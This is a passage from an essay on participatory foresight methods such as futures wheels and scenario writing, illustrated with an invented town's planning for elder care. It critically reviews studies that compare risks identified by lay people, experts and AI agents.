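| Chatbot: third ring | 3.32 | 1.69 | 3.46 |
| Chatbot: free brainstorming | 3.72 | 1.84 | 3.34 |
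| Chatbot: empathy mapping | 4.03 | 2.01 | 3.61 |
| Kidney system: first ring | 3.79 | 1.99 | 3.95 |
| Kidney system: second ring | 3.68 | 1.95 | 3.88 |
| Kidney system: third ring | 2.72 | 1.82 | 3.52 |
| Kidney system: empathy mapping | 3.71 | 1.80 | 3.30 |

For the chatbot, the wheel's risks were no more plausible than those from free brainstorming, and empathy mapping did better than both. For the kidney system, the wheel's first two rings contained more severe risks than empathy mapping did. Perhaps it is easier to imagine being a lonely chatbot user than to see from one patient's position how a transplant system might fail, though with so few teams this is only a guess. It suggests trying both methods on old-age care, which involves both individual families and a whole system.

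### Rings, quiet work and good news

The European Commission treats the third ring as optional and recommends it for exploring long-term consequences. With two consequences per entry, a fourth ring on the town's wheel would add 48 entries, more than the first three rings combined. In the table above, plausibility falls with each ring, most steeply at the third ring of the kidney wheel. These teams followed the rule of unanimity, yet outsiders still found some of their entries implausible. But a town might find consequences in the third ring that it hadn't thought of. The river town keeps three rings and treats the entries in the outermost as questions to investigate.

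The material people read beforehand also affects the outer rings. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had 11 teams make wheels about chatbot companions. The teams comprised 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds. Five teams first read a list of risks supplied by AI practitioners. The other six read an equally long list that AI agents had produced while playing different stakeholders, such as a parent or a regulator.

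Teams with the practitioners' list averaged 5.2 risks in each of the three rings. Teams with the agents' list averaged 5.2 in the first ring, 8.7 in the second and 7.2 in the third. Zhou and colleagues counted these risks but didn't have anyone rate them. Every team had a list, so we don't know whether either list was better than none. The town hands out no list because it wants to know what its residents think of on their own.

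In Glenn's original procedure, the group calls out consequences while a leader writes them down. This is quick, but people have to wait their turn and may hold back ideas they expect others to dislike. In Future Ripples, each participant writes alone for about ten minutes, then presents the two or three ideas that seem most significant, and the group discusses where each belongs. The town alternates in the same way, since writing silently suits finding consequences and discussion suits checking the links between them. Epp and colleagues found that groups of four to six worked best.

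Without a reminder to look for benefits, people may list far more harms. The chatbot teams without AI wrote down 80 risks and 29 benefits, but their instructions had stressed risks. The students in Budapest also found bad futures easier to describe. Govers and colleagues had participants write down consequences without judging them, then colour each one as positive, negative or neutral once the wheel was complete. This keeps people from deciding too early what kind of change it is.

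The town adds a requirement that every branch include something somebody would welcome. The group with the empty building writes, "The river can flood the ground floor and nobody has to be carried out." The facilitators also ask who would welcome it, since a care home in the next town may be glad to gain eighty new customers even if their families are unhappy about it.

### Where the wheel breaks

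On a futures wheel, each entry has one parent, but most real effects have several causes. "The hospital keeps patients who have nowhere to go" comes under the care home's closure, yet it could also happen in a bad flu winter or because home care is short of staff. Someone who later writes a scenario in which the care home stays open may wrongly leave out the hospital's problem.

Snyder's wheel for the National Security Agency partly solved this by using single, double and triple lines for direct, second-order and third-order consequences, so the same entry could be a direct consequence of one thing and a remote consequence of another. The town's residents draw an extra arrow where they see a second cause, starting it from the margin if the cause is unrelated to the care home. They allow only one extra arrow per entry, because a wheel with too many lines soon becomes what Glenn calls "intellectual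 spaghetti".

The rings show only the number of steps from the centre, though they look like a calendar. "Families share cars on Sundays" is in the third ring but might begin within a week of the move, while "The building by the river stands empty" is in the first ring and might still be true in 2040. To record timing, the residents pencil a year beside each entry, which also exposes mistakes, such as an effect that begins before its cause.

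The sheet also doesn't show which effects are strong or weak, or which are likely or remote. Glenn suggests an online version in which the size of each oval shows how many panel members named that consequence. This records how readily people think of a consequence, which may have little to do with how probable it is. As with the story of the pharmacy van, every added link makes the whole chain less likely.

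Later entries tend to be more general as well as more doubtful. In the ratings by Govers and colleagues, the risks for both systems became less specific with each ring but not more severe, at least for teams of graduates thinking about AI. Glenn's procedure may contribute to the loss of specificity, because before each new ring the leader asks the group to forget the change in the centre and think only about the entry in front of them. This helps people get past obvious ideas, but after two such steps nothing ties their ideas to the care home.

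The town's facilitators have each group read its chain aloud from the centre before it writes the third ring. They ask whether the new entry would fit unchanged on a wheel about something else. The group with the empty building had gone from "Teenagers break in" to "Crime rises", which would fit a closed cinema just as well. When the facilitators asked what only this building's closure would change, a retired caretaker remembered that he used to shut the flood gate behind the kitchen, and that nobody else had a key.

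## Writing the scenarios

On the afternoon of the second Saturday, the river town's residents have cards, strips of dated events and a futures wheel with 40 entries, but no scenario. A councillor who reads the entry "Families look after more people at home" can't tell who gets up at six to do it, or what that person gives up. To write a scenario, the residents have to decide who the story is about, when it happens and why things turned out that way.

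### From cards to a page

The facilitators hand out a sheet with five tasks.

1. Choose one person, one place and one date. The person should want something that the change makes easier or harder to get. A character called "an elderly resident" usually wants nothing in particular.
2. Name two or three causes and give each a year. Write who did what, because nobody can check or dispute "care got worse".
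3. Write down what stays the same. All the groups share a short list: the town has about 60,000 people, the river still floods, and care insurance pays roughly what it pays now, with no wage for relatives. A group may change one of these if it tells the reader.
4. Describe a conflict in which both sides have a reason.
5. Underline whatever has to be true for the story to work and that nobody in the group knows to be true. Add any assumptions the story leaves out.

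The shared list matters because a reader can't tell which change made the difference if everything changes at once. The group whose utopia includes a wage for relatives uses its one exception on that.

The group with the rent discount writes this passage, which is invented like everything else about the town:

> On Tuesday, 13 March 2040, Ines Lorenz, a 54-year-old home carer, leaves for her first client at seven. At ten past, Jonas from the top floor comes down to help her father into his support stockings. Since the care home closed in 2031, the home-care service has turned new clients away. In 2036 the housing association, which couldn't let its top-floor flats without lifts, began taking 90 euros off the rent of tenants who help a neighbour every morning. Today Jonas has an exam, and Mrs Aydin from the second floor does the stockings, badly. It is the fourth morning he has missed since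 January. The association wants to cancel his discount. Without it he will move out, and Ines will have to cut her hours.

| Cause in the story | Where the group found it | What the group assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The care home closes in 2031 | The centre of the futures wheel | Nobody opens another home in the next nine years |
| The home-care service turns people away | The wheel's branch on families | Most of the sixty care workers who lost their jobs didn't move into home care |
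| The rent discount starts in 2036 | A resident's note after the guided imagination | The association can't afford lifts, and the law lets it reward tenants this way |
| Ines may cut her hours | The loop on the wheel | Her father has no other relative nearby |

The assumption about the sixty care workers matters most. If most of them had moved into home care, Ines's father would have a paid carer and there would be no story. The residents could include both possibilities on the wheel, with a question between them. A story has to assume one, so another group could write a second scenario based on the other.

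Choosing Ines as the main character also affects whose side the reader takes. The association's housing officer may have had three complaints from old people who sat in their nightclothes until noon. So the facilitators ask each group to add a few lines from the point of view of the person its main character is arguing with.

### Writing as a group

A group writing together has to agree on every sentence or let one member do the writing. Many organisers avoid this by having groups fill in worksheets instead. In *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags (2025) describe one-day dialogues about artificial intelligence with 284 lay people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. They presented the method at a workshop on AI governance during CHI, a human-computer interaction conference.

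One to two weeks beforehand, participants received reading material that experts had checked. At the workshop, groups of mostly four to seven people heard short talks and tried out either generative AI, which produces text and images, or facial processing, such as face recognition. Each group chose one of three prepared topics and a what-if question, such as what would happen if the police used facial processing. The group mapped direct and indirect consequences, much as on a futures wheel, and received cards with risks from the academic literature. The members then voted on the most significant consequences, judged how likely and how serious they were, and worked out who would have to act. Finally, they described a desirable future and the measures that would lead to it. The workshops took six hours, or three and a half in Japan.

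These steps provide causes, consequences, people with roles and a path through time, which are most of the parts of a scenario. But Ullstein and colleagues mainly report requirements and measures. Participants who discussed generative AI, for instance, wanted education, regulation and infrastructure, and those who discussed facial processing wanted limits on its use and ways to opt out. A ministry can use such a list more easily than the story of Ines, but the list doesn't show what happens when two measures conflict, or who has to live with the result.

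The organisers' preparation also makes the results harder to interpret. They chose the topics, and their cards brought experts' worries into the discussion. Participants named bias, inaccurate results and loss of privacy among the risks of facial processing, but we can't tell how many of these they would have thought of without the cards. On the other hand, the organisers mixed ages, genders and levels of AI knowledge in each group, so participants had to explain their ideas to people unlike themselves, which a person writing alone doesn't have to do.

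Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (*Hopeful Failure*, 2026) tried a technique they call Exquisite Tellings in workshops with ten Black American participants. Participants develop stories together and read selectively from the unfinished ones. This gives each of them something to react to without requiring them to approve the whole story.

### Writing alone

A survey can collect many stories without requiring participants to agree on them. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked people in the United States to imagine how personal chatbots might affect users or society five years in the future. They found these people through Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for online research.

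The instructions defined a scenario as a short fictional story with a setting in time and place, characters with motives and goals, and a plot that leads to some impact. They asked participants to write about 300 words, draw on their own experience, and be creative but believable. The survey software rejected stories under 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. Before writing, participants read about what chatbots can do and four things that can go wrong: inaccurate answers, loss of privacy, bias and a poor grasp of context. Afterwards they explained in at least 50 words why the impacts in their story mattered to them. The survey took 45 minutes on average. Participants received $9.75, and those who wrote the best tenth of the stories received an extra $2.

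Kieslich and colleagues collected stories from 135 people and excluded 15 that were not about personal chatbots. They had forbidden AI assistance and blocked pasting, but software for detecting AI-written text still flagged 16 stories. They contacted the writers, and 14 withdrew without disputing the result, which left 106 stories. About one participant in ten had apparently broken the rule, and the share would probably be higher in a survey run today.

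Nearly half of the stories (51) were set in private everyday life and 21 in business. Others concerned creative work (15), medicine (9) and education (6), and only two were about politics. A story could contain more than one kind of impact.

| Impact in the story | Stories out of 106 |
|---|---|
| Good for individuals | 47 |
| Bad for individuals | 40 |
| Bad for society | 26 |
| Good for society | 5 |

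The American writers easily imagined a chatbot that helps someone lose weight or find balance in life, and some imagined many people losing their jobs to chatbots. Hardly any could say how chatbots might make a country better off. Students in Budapest had also struggled to picture a good society with AI.

Some ideas appeared only once. One writer expected the birth rate to fall as people became isolated, and another thought chatbots would lead people to abandon religion. A workshop vote would probably have eliminated both ideas, which is a good reason to collect stories individually. The method is also cheap, since the 106 stories cost $9.75 each, or about $1,000 in total, roughly what one professional facilitator charges for a day.

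But nobody asked the writers any questions. In one story, chatbots help to fight discrimination at work, but the writer doesn't explain how. A facilitator would have asked, and the answer might have been the most interesting part. The writers had also just read a page about chatbots' limitations that covered privacy and wrong answers, which makes their stories on those subjects hard to judge.

The sample leaves out people who don't use online panels, and more than half of the writers had at least a bachelor's degree. The choice of writers seems to affect the scenarios, since 59% of the White participants described bad impacts, compared with 44% of the others. Kieslich and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they regard the result as exploratory because the sample was small.

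### Writing with a language model

Many people find writing fiction difficult, and a language model can write a page in seconds. Persson, Amann and colleagues tried using one with ten managers of the municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden (*Co-Creating the Future with AI*). The managers were new to foresight, but they were not lay participants, since recycling was their job.

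The managers worked in two groups with a table of seven themes, such as product design, sorting and energy. Each group chose one of two or three directions for each theme, for example cheap and abundant energy or volatile prices, and gave its scenario a title. While the managers listened to a presentation, the facilitator typed the choices into ChatGPT with the instruction "Write a future scenario for recycling given this information". The facilitators then revised the drafts with the managers.

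Most of each draft restates the list in full sentences, and the model mainly added causes. For the scenario "Tough match", the list had producers and private companies managing most of the waste. In ChatGPT's version this leads to "a lack of coordination and efficiency", a political judgement that was not in the instructions and that a manager might well reject. In one scenario, the model also described something as good that some participants considered bad. Persson and colleagues report that this started a discussion, which is useful, but it depended on somebody noticing.

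Neither text has a character or a conflict between people, but nobody had asked for them. Newer models write much better stories, and a better instruction would have produced a better draft, but a more fluent text would also make it harder to notice which causes the model had added.

Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that creating a scenario had given them a feeling of ownership and that ChatGPT had added value, but they were less sure that the method was clear. Three of the six thought the scenario they had helped create captured the future best, which Persson and colleagues take as a sign that making a scenario doesn't bias people towards it. But with four scenarios to choose from, one or two people in six would pick their own by chance, so three is weak evidence for or against bias.

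The managers chose the elements and titles of the scenarios, and the company used the results for its strategy, but ChatGPT wrote the explanations of why one thing led to another. Persson and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced one black box, the expert who writes the scenarios, with another, ChatGPT.

In *Futuring Machines* (Tost, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024), participants write throughout, with a language model to help them. The tool gives them the beginning of a story, which can set the year, the place and a character and leave gaps to fill. They can then ask the model for eleven kinds of help. One offers continuations based on a STEEP factor of their choice. Another introduces an unexpected crisis and stops at a phrase such as "Because of that...", so that the writer has to supply the consequence. The writer's words appear in blue and the model's in black, so a group can see how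 much of the story it wrote itself.

The colours don't show influence, because a blue sentence may develop an idea from a black one. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025) asked lay people and software design specialists to describe programs they would like to have, with a language model offering suggestions. It compared the suggestions with the finished texts and found related passages. Some writers used the assistant mainly at the start, and others throughout. One writer's scenario included an answer to the assistant's question about existing tools.

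The team has used its tool with visitors to a university library and during a campus Pride week. According to Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Futuring Machines*, residents of the town of Herzberg have also used it to write about their town's future, which is close to what the river town is doing. But Tost and colleagues were still evaluating the tool in workshops when they presented it, so the case for it is based on its design.

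The river town combines the methods. Each resident writes alone for half an hour, then each table of four reads its members' drafts and revises one. A librarian may use a language model to suggest questions about a draft, but not to write any of it. The town keeps all 24 individual drafts and the six revised scenarios.

### Who writes the scenarios in published research

Researchers often praise scenarios as a way of including ordinary people. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers on emerging technologies to see how often ordinary people write the scenarios. The papers were published between January 2015 and January 2025 and come from the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery.

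People without professional knowledge of the technology wrote the scenarios on their own in 20% of the papers and with experts in another 27%. In 32% of the papers, some of which are also counted in those figures, researchers wrote scenarios on a community's behalf after observing it or talking with its members. Language models wrote the scenarios in two papers.

Barnett and colleagues also graded how much say participants had. In 21 papers, participants only gave opinions, for instance by rating scenarios, and experts had written the scenarios in 19 of these. In 13 papers, participants could change what the researchers had drafted, and in 17 they helped to create the scenarios but had less authority than the researchers. Participants controlled the process and the result in only five papers, and they wrote the scenarios themselves in all five. One of these projects worked with indigenous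 communities in Namibia and Angola, and another with young Black adults.

Writing on someone's behalf can be justified because it lets a researcher include people who don't read or have no time to write. One project in Morocco used picture storyboards for a community where many people can't read. But the researcher then chooses the main character and the conflict, and in the river town those choices decided whose side the reader took. The community should at least be able to read or hear the draft and change it.

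The review covers only computing research, so the proportions may be quite different in town planning or health. Barnett and colleagues also counted some of their own work, including the chatbot study and one of the two papers with scenarios written by a language model.

### How raters judge a scenario

*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) provides the clearest set of rating criteria. It examines whether a law would reduce the harm that AI does in the news media, starting with 50 kinds of harm from an earlier study in which people wrote scenarios about AI in the news.

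The list was necessary because GPT-4 kept repeating the same few ideas when the researchers gave it only a broad theme such as well-being. Nine of its ten stories on well-being involved mental harm, and none involved physical harm. When the instructions included the specific harms, it covered 39 of the 50 adequately.

GPT-4 wrote three stories for each harm, set in the United States in 2029. It then rewrote each story as if a law requiring transparency about AI systems and their output, like Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, were in force. In an online survey, 234 people in the United States each read three pairs of stories and rated both versions from 1 to 5.

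| Criterion | What raters judged | Original story | Change in the rewritten story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad or serious the situation is | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| Plausibility | Whether it is reasonable to think this may happen | 3.94 | −0.03 |
| Magnitude | How many people the harm could affect | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| Specificity to vulnerable groups | How far the risk falls on people in poor health or a weak social position | 3.06 | −0.13 |

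The criteria are useful because they separate qualities that people tend to mix up, such as specificity and magnitude. The story of Ines would probably score high on specificity, since it includes the detail that her father can't dress himself. Its magnitude score would depend on whether raters considered one family or every building without a lift.

The scores are weaker evidence about the law. In one story, an AI news generator invents a scandal and a candidate drops out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries a label and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. The label works because GPT-4 wrote the story that way, and the raters judged how bad the new ending was. Neither the rewriting nor the ratings could show whether real readers would pay any attention to a label.

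### Why plausible doesn't mean probable

Plausibility ratings hardly changed, from 3.94 to 3.91, although the two versions of a story can't both come true. The United States either has such a law in 2029 or it doesn't. If the ratings were probabilities, a high figure for one version would require a low figure for the other. But raters can consistently give many incompatible versions 4 out of 5 for plausibility, because the question was only whether something may happen.

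Researchers use the word "plausible" in different ways. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), a scenario is sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", meaning that it could occur. *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) notes that there is no agreement on what the term means or how to apply it. An average of six raters' scores may therefore combine answers to six different questions.

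Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, as with the story of the pharmacy van, but a detail that explains events also makes it more convincing. The empty top-floor flats do this by giving the housing association a motive. A group that follows the five tasks on the sheet will therefore write stories that seem more likely than simpler ones but are actually less likely.

Raters also judge how plausible a scenario is by what they have already seen. In 2018, most people would have found it far-fetched that schools around the world would close for months within two years. Similarly, a home carer and a thirty-year-old office worker will disagree about how plausible Jonas's story is because they have seen different things, but this doesn't change how probable the story is.

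Plausibility still matters. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) questions the sharp distinction between the two and suggests that blurring it could open up new ways of making scenarios. A low rating can also reveal a mistake that makes a story impossible, such as an effect that comes before its cause. Schmidt-Scheele, in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, found that people who hadn't helped to build a scenario needed to find it plausible before they would use it, though this alone wasn't enough. The river town therefore has each group give its scenario to another group, which marks the sentence it finds hardest to believe and writes down why, instead of giving a plausibility score. In the story of Ines, the readers mark the rent discount, because one of them works for a housing association and doubts that it could cancel a tenant's discount over four missed mornings.

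## Judging whether lay scenarios are more varied

After two Saturdays, the river town has 75 cards, 24 drafts and six finished scenarios. A councillor might reasonably ask whether half a dozen specialists could have thought of the same possibilities in an afternoon. People who favour lay participation usually answer that the specialists would all have missed the same things, because they share training and professional interests.

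Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) argue in *Anticipating Impacts* that most lists of the harm artificial intelligence could do come from experts or from reviews of what experts have written, and that the harms people find depend on who asks the questions. In support, they cite a 2020 article by Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni on expert biases in technology foresight.

Shared training would matter because specialists with the same background may all miss the same thing. In the invented town, suppose each of six specialists has a 30% chance, independently of the others, of thinking of the home carers' unpaid hours between the morning and evening shifts. The chance that all six miss them is 0.7^6, or about 12%. If none of the six has ever worked such a shift, each may have only a 3% chance, and the chance that all six miss them rises to 83%. Doubling the panel with people of the same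 background lowers that only to 69%. A single home carer taking part would probably mention the unpaid hours early on.

Shared interests can lead people to leave out things they know. The nursing manager may know about the unpaid hours but omit them because they save her service money.

This reasoning applies to anyone whose experience differs from the panel's, not only to lay people. A panel of a nurse, a bus planner, a hydrologist and a trade union official might do as well as the residents.

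### Counting what the residents add

The invented council asks six specialists, who haven't seen the residents' work, to list what could shape old-age care in the town by 2040. Two people who took no part in either exercise then merge the duplicates. This leaves 20 distinct factors from the specialists and 18 from the residents.

| Who raised it | Matters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 9 | The number of over-80s, training places for nurses, interest rates on building loans |
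| Both | 11 | Floods, staff shortages, flats without lifts |
| Residents only | 7 | The carers' unpaid hours, the key to the flood gate, shame about asking for help |

Both sides can quote a figure from the same table, because the gain in coverage depends on which group's list is the starting point. The residents add 7 matters to the specialists' 20, an increase of 35%, while the specialists add 9 to the residents' 18, an increase of 50%.

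The 35% overstates the benefit of asking residents, because any second group would have added something. Suppose the council asks another six specialists, who list 19 matters, 14 of them already on the first panel's list. They add 5, or 25%, so the town gains only two more matters by asking residents instead of a second panel. The residents' group was also four times as large and had far more time. A fair test would give both groups the same number of people and hours.

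The figure also depends on how finely the two people sort the matters. If they count the carers' unpaid hours as part of "staff shortages", and merge two more of the residents' matters into shared ones, the residents' list shrinks from 18 matters to 15, of which 11 are still shared. The residents then add 4, or 20%, even though the material being sorted is the same.

The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many matters both groups missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. With lists of 20 and 18 matters, 11 of them shared, the same method gives 20 × 18 / 11, or about 33 matters in all. The two groups found 27 between them, so about six are missing. The method assumes that every matter is equally easy to think of, but everyone mentions obvious ones such as staff shortages, which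 inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the two groups tend to notice different things, the estimate will be too high. It is useful mainly as a reminder that the groups didn't find everything.

### Experts, lay people and AI agents on the same wheel

The closest test of the claim is *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), which examined the risks that four AI products might bring. The products were a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a griefbot that imitates a dead relative, and a "death app", an imagined platform that would put people considering assisted dying in touch with providers.

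For each of the four products, six experts and six lay people filled in a three-ring futures wheel on a screen, for a total of 24 experts and 24 lay people. The experts were software developers and designers for the chatbot, school staff for the toy, psychologists for the griefbot, and doctors and nurses for the death app. Another 18 experts and 18 lay people did the same for the toy, the griefbot and the death app, but could ask a language model for suggestions.

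Fröhling and colleagues also had six AI agents work through the same wheel, 30 times for each product. All six ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and each had an attitude to AI, such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic". Language models then separated risks from benefits and removed duplicates in both the people's and the agents' entries.

The table below uses the counts in the paper's appendix. Spread is the normalised index from the card sorting, here calculated over the six PESTEL categories. A systemic risk is one that could have a large effect on public health, safety, rights or society as a whole.

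| Product | Who filled in the wheel | Distinct risks | Spread (0–1) | Listed as systemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | AI agents | 25 | 0.62 | 21 |
| | Experts | 30 | 0.38 | 10 |
| | Lay people | 14 | 0.28 | 4 |
| Toy | AI agents | 27 | 0.42 | 27 |
| | Experts | 10 | 0.34 | 7 |
| | Lay people | 14 | 0.50 | 7 |
| | Experts with AI help | 23 | 0.33 | 8 |
| | Lay people with AI help | 13 | 0.15 | 4 |
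| Griefbot | AI agents | 32 | 0.71 | 31 |
| | Experts | 17 | 0.20 | 5 |
| | Lay people | 18 | 0.24 | 13 |
| | Experts with AI help | 33 | 0.42 | 8 |
| | Lay people with AI help | 33 | 0.45 | 8 |
| Death app | AI agents | 26 | 0.76 | 24 |
| | Experts | 7 | 0.53 | 11 |
| | Lay people | 20 | 0.69 | 9 |
| | Experts with AI help | 32 | 0.64 | 20 |
| | Lay people with AI help | 23 | 0.70 | 7 |

Without AI help, lay people found 66 risks across the four products and experts found 64. Lay people's risks were spread more evenly across the categories for every product except the chatbot. This mildly supports the claim that lay scenarios are more varied, but each group had only six people and the lists were very short. For example, experts found seven risks for the death app, one of them political. If the model that sorted the risks had classified that one as social, the experts' spread would have fallen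 from 0.53 to 0.33.

The griefbot results only partly support the argument from shared training. All six experts were psychologists, and 15 of their 17 risks were social, as the argument would predict. But 16 of the lay people's 18 risks were social too.

The systemic column wrongly gives the experts 11 systemic risks for the death app out of a total of seven. The paper's main results chart gives seven out of seven. The two sources also disagree about the toy and the griefbot, so the shares for people without AI help are only approximate.

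The abstract describes lay people's concerns as generally less systemic. According to the appendix, they were less systemic than the agents' risks for every product, but not always less systemic than the experts'. For the toy, lay people's and experts' concerns were about equally systemic. For the griefbot, lay people's were clearly more systemic, with 13 systemic risks to the experts' 5 in the appendix, and 43% to 12% in the main text. The main text also states that political and economic concerns were absent from people's answers, but the appendix lists six economic risks and one political risk from lay people without AI help.

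The agents' high systemic scores come partly from their instructions. The third-round prompt included an instruction to list systemic consequences and a definition of the term. The raters saw a definition too. The agents' totals are also inflated, because the model that removed duplicates checked only for items with exactly the same meaning. Of the 21 systemic risks the agents listed for the chatbot, 12 mention mental health, and "Mental health emergencies rise globally" and "Widespread mental health decline burdens healthcare systems" count as two separate risks.

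### Likelihood and novelty

A set of scenarios could cover many topics and still tell readers nothing new. To check for this, Fröhling and colleagues asked professionals, including lawyers, designers and developers, to rate the risks without knowing where they came from. One group of 170 rated the risks that agents proposed, and another group of 120 rated those that people proposed. The appendix gives averages for three of the products, with lay people and experts combined.

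| Product | Source of the risks | Ratings that called the risk systemic | Likelihood (1–5) | Novelty (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | AI agents | 86% | 3.79 | 2.88 |
| | People alone | 68% | 3.71 | 3.11 |
| | People with AI help | 54% | 3.46 | 2.75 |
| Griefbot | AI agents | 78% | 3.71 | 2.95 |
| | People alone | 52% | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| | People with AI help | 66% | 3.75 | 2.89 |
| Death app | AI agents | 78% | 3.79 | 2.88 |
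| | People alone | 63% | 3.81 | 2.98 |
| | People with AI help | 63% | 3.69 | 2.84 |

For the chatbot, the paper reports only the agents' results. The risks they came up with had a novelty score of 2.64, the lowest of the four products, probably because people have been discussing chatbots for years.

In the appendix, differences in novelty between people's and agents' risks are small and go in both directions. People's risks scored lower on severity in all six comparisons, and mostly level or lower on likelihood. The main text instead describes people's risks as much less novel, with averages between 1 and 2.3, and as likelier and more severe. The appendix combines lay people with experts, so it can't show which group had more novel ideas. People's and agents' risks also had different raters, which is another reason not to give much weight to a gap of 0.1.

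Raters did see one advantage in the risks people wrote without AI help, scoring them higher on whether they were present only in the product concerned. For the toy, these risks scored 3.54, compared with 3.02 for both the agents' risks and those people wrote with AI help. For the death app, they scored 3.54, compared with 2.87 for the agents' risks and 2.64 for those people wrote with AI help. For the griefbot, the three scores differed little.

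For the toy, the lay entries were more specific than those of the school staff. Lay people thought that children with the toy might get ahead of the curriculum and be bored at school, or lose friends who felt that the toy came first. The school staff wrote "Over-reliance on technology" and "Privacy and data concerns", which would fit almost any AI product. But for the griefbot, lay people also wrote "Society could collapse" and "A lot of people could die". A count of distinct risks gives these the same weight as the risk that a child will be bored at school.

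AI help added far more risks to the experts' lists than to the lay people's. For the three products assessed both with and without AI help, the experts' total rose from 34 to 88 and the lay people's from 52 to 69. On the toy, the spread of lay people's risks fell from 0.50 to 0.15 with AI help, and 12 of their 13 risks were in the social category. For the death app, three of the seven systemic risks that lay people listed with AI help were about misinformation. Chance may explain some of this, because different people took part in the two conditions, but a town that puts a language model at every table may not get a broader discussion.

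All 84 people worked alone at a screen, without neighbours' complaints to listen to, anyone to argue with about a link in the wheel or a facilitator to ask "why?". They were therefore closer to Jungk's passers-by in Vienna than to the members of a future workshop. A group might have done better, or it might have voted away its unusual ideas. The death app is also a hard subject for lay people in particular, because it doesn't exist and they had no experience of it to draw on, whereas many residents of the river town have looked after a parent.

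### What lay writers raised in surveys

In the summer of 2023, Kieslich and colleagues asked residents of the European Union to write a short story about how generative AI might harm the news five years later. After removing stories that were off topic or looked AI-written, they had 119. The writers were 35 news consumers, 41 people who worked in fields such as journalism, marketing or creative writing, and 43 people who worked in information technology. The stories contained 50 kinds of harm, and GPT-4 later relied on that list for its stories about transparency laws.

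The paper marks which group raised each harm, so the coverage calculation works on real data.

| Group | Writers | Harms raised, out of 50 | Raised by this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Content creators | 41 | 26 | 4 |
| Technology developers | 43 | 30 | 5 |

The two professional groups together raised 39 harms. The consumers added 11 more, a 28% increase, although they were the smallest group. Their additions included mental harm, media fatigue and no longer knowing which source to believe.

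This is the best figure available in favour of lay writers, but the instructions explain part of it. Kieslich and colleagues assigned each group a type of main character, so consumers had to write about a news consumer and creators about a content creator. Someone writing about a reader is more likely to describe what the news does to that reader's mind. If the developers had written about readers too, they might have thought of mental harm.

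The comparison also depends on how the stories were coded. The list contains "hacking", which only developers raised, and "cybersecurity", which only consumers raised. Merging the two would cut the consumers' additions to ten. Consumers are also the only group credited with copyright, because one of them wrote about an illustrator who recognises his own drawing in an AI image. Content creators didn't include copyright harm in their stories, but they stressed copyright protection more than any other group when the survey asked about remedies, so they had evidently thought of it. A list taken from stories records only what people chose to write about, and each person wrote just one story.

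Kieslich and colleagues compared their results with published expert lists of the risks of language models and image generators. They concluded that the stories added the economic pressure on news workers and the moral dilemmas that come with it, such as whether a journalist should use an unreliable tool to save time. But they credit these additions to the creators and developers, who know the work first-hand, so the finding supports asking people with different jobs more than asking lay people.

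*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of subjects and people. It recruited 295 people in the United States, balanced across five ethnic categories and two age groups. Participants named tasks for today's AI and for a much stronger version five to ten years away, and picked the task they thought AI would change most. They then described what could go wrong through misuse or failure, and what people would lose or gain if nobody developed AI for that task.

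Of the answers about misuse, 35% mentioned social or psychological effects and 33% mentioned economic ones. About one in eight mentioned manipulation, with similar shares for misinformation and mental harm, and about one in seventeen mentioned human extinction. Mun and colleagues compared the answers with an expert list by Solaiman and colleagues. They judged that participants had added, or described in more detail, distrust in AI, distrust in institutions and stalled progress. About 5 or 6% of answers mentioned each kind of distrust.

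It is debatable whether distrust was missing from the expert list. According to Kieslich and colleagues, that list has a category called "trustworthiness and autonomy". A reader comparing categories would say the experts had covered the subject, but one looking for the specific worry that patients will stop believing their doctors might not. In both surveys, the researchers who decided what the experts had missed had also collected the lay answers and were arguing for the method. It would be better to have people with no stake in the result compare the two lists without knowing which group wrote which.

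Mun and colleagues also had GPT-4 code three quarters of the answers, using categories that three of them had developed from the other quarter. Its agreement with the human coders was moderate to substantial. If a new kind of harm appeared only in GPT-4's share of the answers, the model could hardly identify it except by filing it under "new code". The procedure is therefore most likely to miss rare ideas, which are the reason for asking 295 people rather than 30.

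Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022) ran an earlier test of crowds, on the effects of algorithmic decisions on society. Kieslich and colleagues, who include Diakopoulos, cite it as showing that crowdsourcing is a valuable way to find diverse effects.

### Lay people's shared omissions

In all three studies, lay people hardly mentioned the environment, whereas expert lists routinely include the energy that AI uses. None of the 84 people who filled in a wheel listed an environmental risk, and none of the 119 stories about the news mentioned the environmental cost of AI. In the American survey, under 2% of the answers about harm mentioned the environment, and one of these was about an AI hampering the fight against climate change by doing its task badly.

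Lay people therefore also leave out some of the same things as each other. They may not have taken the same degree, but they follow much of the same news. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that all three of their groups wrote about disinformation and lost jobs because these dominate public debate. The Budapest students similarly drew on a common stock of films. The river town's residents wrote about floods because their river floods, and residents of a town on a hill might have produced no environmental cards until a facilitator asked.

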